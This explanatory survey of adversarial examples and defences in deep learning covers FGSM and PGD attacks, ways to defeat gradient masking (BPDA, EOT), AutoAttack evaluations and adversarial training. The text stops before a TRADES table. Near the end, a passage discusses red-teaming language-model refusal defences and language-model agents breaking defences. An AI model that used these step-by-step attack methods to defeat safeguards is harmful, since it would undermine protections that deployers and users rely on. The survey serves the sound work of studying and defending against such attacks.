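# Defences against adversarial examples in deep learning: adversarial training, data augmentation, over-parameterisation, low precision and k-winners-take-all activations

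## What adversarial examples are and what a defence has to achieve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then assigns the photograph to another class, often with high confidence. Spam filters, malware detectors and voice assistants are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but researchers have developed most defences on image classifiers, where they can run the same attacks on the same pictures and compare results.

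Two groups described the problem in 2013. Working in computer security, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) changed malicious PDF files step by step, in whatever direction lowered a malware detector's score, until the detector classified them as harmless. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, appeared at a conference in 2013 and was posted online four years later. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and found them for every image network they studied. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but a chosen perturbation about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of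 networks.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

Most of the figures in this field come from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. A neural network passes the numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies an activation function, a simple non-linear rule such as "keep positive values, set negative ones to zero".

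The loss measures how wrong an answer is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is then about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and 2.3 if it is 10%. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. To find which way to adjust them, the training program computes a gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each individual weight.

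The same calculation, with the weights held fixed, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the direction and rate at which that value affects the loss. An attacker uses it to change the image so that the loss increases, whereas training changes the weights to reduce the loss.

### The threat model

Testing a defence requires a definition of "slightly altered". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Given a natural input x and a distance measure D, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make.

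For images, D is normally a norm of the difference between the two pictures. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every value at once, each by at most ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. On CIFAR-10 the common choice is L-infinity with ε = 8/255. Digital images store each value as one of 256 levels, so this limit allows a shift of eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

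The attacker's budget has to be limited. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. A limit can also be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than half the range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

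A defence's threat model states what it assumes about the attacker's budget, goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, so resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works on a substitute model and hopes that the result transfers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, as cryptographers do, because a method that works only while it is secret will eventually fail.

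They also acknowledge that small-norm budgets match real threats poorly. A malware author needs a file to run and get past the detector, however much it has changed. They defend the convention on the grounds that it is precise enough to be proved wrong, and that a model which fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

### How invisible changes add up

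The simplest classifier that can go wrong in this way is linear. It computes a score, w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. An attacker who wants to lower the score and may change each pixel value by at most ε does best by subtracting ε wherever the weight is positive and adding ε wherever it is negative. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

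Put in the numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the total shift is

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003 to the change in score, but together the changes move an image with a score of 0.9 just onto the wrong side of the boundary. Before the change, a classifier that converts scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function would have assigned that image to the right class with 71% probability.

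Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is about 0.017, smaller than the attacker's by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. This is why a network can classify grainy photographs correctly but misclassify an attacked picture that looks unchanged.

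Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They blamed the near-linearity of deep networks, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Designers build modern networks from nearly linear pieces because such networks are easier to train, so a perturbation that would defeat a linear model ought to defeat a deep one too.

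### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The linear view leads directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as if it were linear around the image and makes the best move for that case:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, using the correct label y.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
3. Add ε times that sign to each pixel value, and clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1.

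The altered input is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). The attack needs only one gradient, so it takes about as much computation as one training step. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on handwritten digits from MNIST, with a large budget of ε = 0.25. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

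A deep network is not exactly linear, of course, and over a whole budget the loss can bend. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip each value back to within ε of the original, and to the valid range.
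4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. For a more thorough search, begin again from other random points and keep the worst result.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used PGD with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, so four steps in the same direction take a pixel from its original value to the limit. Using more steps and starting points makes the attack stronger. At a budget of 0.3, one of their MNIST networks trained to resist attack kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps from 20 starting points.

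PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, since it can stop at a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images and found many separate peaks, nearly all of about the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence covers only the networks they tried, and the conjecture's assumptions no longer hold when a defence distorts the gradient.

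### Why networks have adversarial examples

The linear explanation accounts for the success of FGSM and partly for transfer between models, though Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that it explained every mistake. They found that when a deep network and a plain linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. One would expect this if both models are roughly linear and have learned from the same data.

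Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a flaw in the argument. With more pixels, an attacker can shift the classifier's score further, but the score on an ordinary image also grows, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, trained linear classifiers at both sizes, and found that the perturbations needed to fool them were equally visible. They also built a task with no adversarial examples, in which the left half of every image is noise and the right half is either all black or all white. A linear classifier learns to weight the right half evenly, and the only way to fool it is to turn that half grey, which would make a person unsure too.

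The arithmetic of the worked example is correct, but a shift of 0.96 is dangerous only if natural images have scores within 0.96 of the boundary. Tanay and Griffin suggest that the boundary often does lie that close. Natural images hardly vary in some directions, so a classifier can tilt its boundary along those directions without losing accuracy, bringing the boundary near every image. They worked this out for linear classifiers, where stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effect.

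In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from the data. They define a feature as any function of the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. Training rewards only usefulness, so if faint patterns that people do not perceive predict "cat", the network will use them alongside ears and whiskers. An attacker can then reverse these patterns while leaving the ears unchanged.

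They tested this idea by slightly perturbing each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network classified it as some other class, then relabelling it with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat", for example. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random. When every class was given one fixed wrong label, so that the features a person could see were consistently matched with the wrong class, the network still scored 43.7%. The same network design trained on the original data reaches 95.3%.

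That is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations carry real information about the classes. It does not show that all of them do, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. The two accounts are also more compatible than they look, since one describes how a network adds up small signals and the other explains why doing so helps it classify.

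Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They propose superposition as a possible cause, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can change one by slightly changing many others. When toy models represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made them more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

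*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. The researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until an undefended CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident of a given class, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images spread over. They found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. If the region that the network confidently labels "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to some part of it. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as resistance to attack rose, but it was still around 250 in the most resistant ones. This is a correlation, and adversarial training could well produce both effects independently.

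If Ilyas and colleagues are right that the fragile patterns help to classify ordinary images, a defence that stops a network from using them may cause it to get more ordinary images wrong.

### What a defence has to achieve

For that reason, a defence needs two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within the budget. The attacker may also leave an image unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. A small gap between the two doesn't by itself show that a defence is good. A program that labels every image "cat" has no gap, because no alteration changes its answer, but its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both only 10%.

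Strictly, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if no perturbation within the budget fools the model, but nobody can check every perturbation. In practice, testers run a set of strong attacks, usually the standard AutoAttack collection, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues note, the result is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower the figure but not raise it.

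RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, also lists an undefended one for comparison. This model is a WideResNet-28-10, a common medium-sized design, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%, lower than the 10% that a program would get by always answering "cat".

Five measures aim to raise that figure above zero, each by changing a different part of the system. Adversarial training replaces the training images with adversarial examples newly generated against the current network, so that the network learns to lower its worst-case loss. Data augmentation and extra data change the amount and variety of the training data, using cropped, flipped or blended versions of existing images, or new images, including synthetic ones from a generative model. Over-parameterisation makes the model larger, on the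 reasoning that a boundary that avoids the whole neighbourhood of every image has to be more complex than one that only separates the images. Low precision stores or computes weights or activations with so few bits that rounding may remove a small disturbance. A k-winners-take-all activation replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero.

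Low precision and k-winners-take-all activations also disturb the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow. An attack on such a network may fail because the defence has removed the adversarial examples, or because they still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them, which is called gradient masking.

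## How to test whether a defence works

Almost any defence looks strong against a weak attack, and the people who designed the defence usually choose the attack. Carlini and colleagues write that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to have evaluated them incorrectly or incompletely. Before choosing among the five measures, readers therefore need to know which published figures to trust.

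Testing on more images can still miss failures that an attacker would find. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one. A defender also has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Carlini and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, which a tester who knows how the defence works designs to break it once it is complete. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them on earlier defences.

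### Three kinds of masked gradient

Many defences fail these tests because they rely on gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three ways a defence's design can cause it and gives an attack for each.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because one step of the defence has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 before passing the image to the network. Both 0.48 and 0.481 become 1/3, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero. The gradient is the product of the derivatives of successive steps, so it is also zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. But the image is no safer, because raising 0.48 by 8/255 gives 0.511, which rounds to 2/3.

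The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, when the network computes its answer, and substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass, when the program computes the gradient. Rounding changes values only a little, so the attacker can treat it as a step that returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. For a rounding step g and a classifier f, this gives

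∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it usually succeeds. The attack works far less well, or not at all, if it uses the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers had reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The attack replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp and reduced this accuracy to 0%. The designers had also reported 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. The attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. The combined network had been trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a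 stronger one.

Random gradients come from defences that change the input or the network by chance each time they run. One such defence resized each image to a random size and added a random border. A gradient that the attacker computes for one size and border may be useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step:

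∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁ to tₙ are n random transformations. Averaging ten draws reduces the random error to about a third of its size, since the error shrinks with the square root of n. The designers of the resizing defence had tried an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed anything larger as computationally impossible. With EOT, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

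Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as a defence that cleans the image by running it through a network repeatedly before classification. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, the attacker receives about 10⁻¹⁵ of it. If each round multiplies it by 1.5, it grows more than 600 million times. The attacker can avoid this by changing variables to search only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, or by using BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. BPDA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence of this kind, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

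Some attacks avoid gradients and use only the network's outputs. A score-based attack changes the image a little, checks whether the correct class has become less probable, and keeps the change if it has. A decision-based attack uses only the final label. It can start from an image that the network misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Such attacks need many queries, and against a randomised defence they also have to average over repeated runs.

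A transfer attack, which relies on a substitute network, is easier to run but a poor test. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). They therefore can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%, and few defences claim much more than that.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

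Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that, by their own count, broke six of these completely, although two kept a few per cent accuracy. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model before classifying it. That attack succeeded 45% of the time. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training and showed no sign of masking. Athalye and colleagues could not push either below the accuracy its designers had claimed.

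Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share who did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the defences had improved as well, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from recent leading conferences. These covered a wide range of ideas, including a k-winners-take-all network, an ensemble of low-precision networks called EMPIR, and Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images. They read each paper and its code, wrote down why the original test might have missed something, and built an attack from those guesses. All thirteen defences were weaker than reported, and most were no better than an undefended model. The designers of twelve confirmed the results.

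These breaks needed no new attack techniques, because the designers had mostly chosen the wrong objective for their own attacks or run them badly. One defence used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious inputs. Its designers' adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes together, although raising one is enough to fool the system, so part of the small change allowed to each input did not help. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought the evaluation looked sound and expected the defence to hold, but attacking each wrong class in turn reduced one version from 55% to 37% and another from 30% to 11%.

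In another case, the designers wrote their own PGD and left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. A confident network has a tiny gradient, sometimes below 10⁻⁵, so the attack barely changed the input. The error showed up when the loss function was changed. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and more than 32% with another, where the usual difference is a few percentage points.

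Tramèr and colleagues recommend simple attacks, because a tester can find out why a simple attack fails. They also recommend a consistent objective, so that a higher value always brings the attacker closer to success. They warn against reusing their attacks as templates. Several of the thirteen designers had taken an adaptive attack from an older paper without adapting it to the new defence.

### One network, seven results

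The ensemble-diversity defence shows how much the settings of a single attack can change the result. It trains several networks together and adds a term to the loss that rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, so that a perturbation that fools one network should be less likely to fool the others. Its designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual budget.

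Nothing in this design hides the gradient, so ordinary PGD ought to work. The designers had run it for ten steps of ε/10 each. Ten such steps move a pixel value by ε at most. From PGD's random starting point, however, a value near one limit has to travel almost 2ε to reach the other. The attack could not reach much of the region it was supposed to search. Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' own trained network and changed only the attack:

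| Attack on the same network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| As the designers ran it | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, and the defence kept 10% accuracy, or 7% after repeated runs. A different attack, by Brendel and Bethge, succeeded on images where PGD had failed from every starting point. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. A tester who saw that PGD had stopped improving might therefore have overestimated the defence.

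The original results already suggested a problem. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained network by 30.4% to 27.8%, which the main text did not mention. PGD was also a weaker attack than a variant that differs only in starting from the unaltered image. The attack's short reach may explain this, because a distance of ε is enough to reach any edge of the allowed range from the middle, but not from other starting points.

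### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since so much depends on settings, one solution is an attack that has none to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together AutoAttack from four parts:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
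2. The same method with a different loss, run against nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The second part guards against a numerical trap. A network computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that the three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, and that the highest belongs to the correct class. The probability of that class is then about 98%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no decision, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein replace that loss with a ratio of score differences, the Difference of Logits Ratio. In its basic form,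 for a correctly classified image, it is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in order. Here it equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and after multiplication by 100 it is still −0.5. It rises to zero as the second class draws level with the correct one.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

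RobustBench ranks defences using AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the attack at budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and list any lower accuracy that another attack achieves. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the entry rules. A classifier must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same answer every time it runs on the same image, and contain no optimisation loop, meaning a new search for each input. These conditions correspond closely to the shattered, random and vanishing gradients described in the 2018 re-evaluation. A public paper must describe the method, and the designers must normally share the trained model.

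A defence may therefore be missing from the leaderboard because AutoAttack cannot test it fairly, so its absence does not prove it weak. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the ranking, but they knew of no defence based solely on zero gradients that achieved competitive robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind but criticises it for lacking a systematic set of undefended models for comparison. Without one, readers cannot easily see how much each defence reduces clean accuracy.

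Models that meet all the conditions can still get too high a score. AutoAttack gave a k-winners-take-all network a score of 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% its designers had claimed, but running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered the score to 7.4%. After this case, Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points. Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences as Croce's group and completely broke two that AutoAttack had only partly broken. They argue that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust, and conclude that no automatic tool can replace an attack that a person designs for a specific defence.

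### Warning signs

Several patterns in a results table suggest that an attack failed because it was inadequate rather than because the model is robust. Athalye and colleagues list most of the patterns below, and the later re-evaluations supply further examples. Readers can often check for them without running any code.

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats PGD. PGD can do everything FGSM does and more, so it has probably got stuck.
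- An attack that uses only outputs, or one that transfers from another network, beats a white-box attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples made on another network.
- Random perturbations fool the network where gradient attacks do not.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images. One defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture the same mid-grey. Its designers took the curve as evidence against masking, because accuracy had at least fallen. At the normal budget of 0.031, a better attack brought it from 57% to under 5%.
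- A larger budget hardly increases the attacker's success.
- The attack used few steps or a single starting point, and the paper does not show what happens with more.
- Adding steps to a weak attack changes nothing. With a poorly chosen step size, the loss stops rising after a few steps wherever it happens to be, as Croce and Hein found for PGD. A flat curve is reassuring only if other step sizes, losses and kinds of attack give the same result.
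- The adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence.

None of these signs proves that a defence is broken, and a defence that shows none of them may still be weak. A paper can also respond to every item on a checklist without fully doing what each one asks. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the longer checklist of Carlini and colleagues item by item, but under "adaptive attacks" it lists two standard attacks alongside one built for the model. An existing attack may be a good test, but it is adaptive only if someone has changed it to target the defence.

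### Automating the test

Designing an attack by hand for every defence takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate more of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that searches for good combinations of attacks, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a testing tool with more than 50 attacks that looks for gradient masking before it runs the most computationally demanding ones. One check measures how close an attack has come to a peak of the loss. Another estimates robustness from how well the network's internal features separate the classes, and takes about a thirtieth of the time. Its ranking of models agrees with AutoAttack's to a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, so the two put roughly nine pairs of models out of ten in the same order. The estimate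 is useful for deciding what to test first, but it cannot reveal a defence that AutoAttack itself overrates, and it has so far been validated only on convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. When the tool flagged a set-up for masking, it was right 92% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed.

Recent studies still find the failures that such tools are meant to detect. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) re-examined defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and sampled too little of its randomness, much as testers had in 2018. The claimed robustness collapsed once both errors were fixed. Li and colleagues (2025) found masking in TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training, at certain training settings.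 An attack by Guo and colleagues gave lower robustness figures than AutoAttack for 16 of 20 defended models.

Language-model agents might take over the work of reading a defence and designing an attack for it, which Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible to automate. According to Talluri's summary of a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and others, the agent that did best on exercise-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of the defences in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. These results, from models of early 2025, mainly show that success on tidy exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

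Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluation has become harder as the field has moved from image classifiers to language models. With images, a tester knows what counts as a mistake, how much the attacker may change the image and which quantity to maximise. With a language model meant to refuse harmful requests, "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker may type anything. Gradients are also much less useful, because text is made of separate units that cannot change by tiny amounts. People still found better attacks than automatic methods did. Testers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can then score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter.

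Some researchers reply that anyone working on real security problems has to accept this. Rando and colleagues agree that real vulnerabilities are worth studying, but they prefer to measure scientific progress on narrow, exactly defined problems. They count resistance to small perturbations as one of these, and say it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

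## Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it, is the only one of the five defences whose gains have held up under repeated testing with adaptive attacks.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on natural images as low as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. With θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, the objective is

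min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ is larger than ε.

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, and PGD approximates it. E averages this loss over images x and their labels y, in practice over the training set. For the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that make this average as small as possible. Statisticians have studied objectives of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

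If the highest loss for an image is below 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can change the prediction. In practice, PGD can underestimate the highest loss, and the training loss is measured only on the training images, so a low value does not prove that the network will resist a better attack or classify new images correctly.

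### The training loop

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, from a random start, for a set number of steps.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights, discard the perturbed images and draw the next batch.

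The program has to generate new perturbations each time because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones. A careful tester would run PGD from several starting points per image, but the program doesn't need to during training. Mądry and colleagues point out that training passes over the data many times, and each image gets a new random start on every pass.

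On MNIST, the researchers could see part of what the network had learned. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were still in use. Each rescaled the image and set everything below a threshold to zero, which erases any small change to a dark pixel. The researchers then tried to build such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled these networks on every test image.

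### Why the weight update works, and where the argument is approximate

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss an attacker can cause on an image, and δ* the perturbation that causes it. If the loss is smooth in the weights and δ* is the only maximiser, then

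∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with both gradients taken with respect to θ.

A tiny change in the weights moves the worst perturbation, δ*, slightly, but near a maximum a small move hardly changes the loss. The program can therefore treat δ* as fixed when differentiating the loss with respect to the weights.

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The usual activation function has a kink at zero, so the loss is not smooth everywhere, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD may also stop at a local peak, but they argue that the theorem still applies to the region around that peak, so the update reduces the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that the update can be misleading if the perturbation is far from the worst one, and that in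 practice people usually stop the search early.

Another difficulty is that training on one of several equally bad perturbations can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations cause the same highest loss, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). Training on the first perturbation moves the weights in the direction (−1, −2). The first loss then falls at a rate of 5, but the second rises at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss goes up. Moving in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

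Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to a corollary in the paper by Mądry and colleagues, which had stated that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. The original proof showed that a step along the gradient raises this loss, but that does not imply that a step the other way lowers it. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that also considers the other perturbations that maximise the loss. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method uses a finite set of adversarial examples to approximate the direction of steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and training was more stable. However, ordinary PGD training did better on networks built from the most common components,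 which Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, modelled adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns making their best response to each other. They proved that the game may never converge, even when the classifier is linear and a robust solution exists.

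The evidence for adversarial training comes from experiments. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily, and the networks resisted attacks that were not used in training.

### TRADES: weighing clean against robust accuracy

The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) added one by splitting a classifier's robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered images it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of images it gets right that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across.

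A simple example of the conflict between accuracy and robustness uses points on a line from 0 to 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but the next stripe is never more than ε away, so an attacker who can move a point by up to ε always succeeds. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its prediction. Its robust error is therefore 50%, compared with 100% for the accurate classifier.

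Their method, TRADES, has one term in the loss for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x′)), with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

f(x) is the list of the network's class probabilities for x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct predictions on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original prediction was correct. PGD searches for the x′ that changes the output most. It has to start a little way from x, because the divergence is at its minimum at x and its gradient there is zero.

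The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets the exchange rate between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 at several values and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

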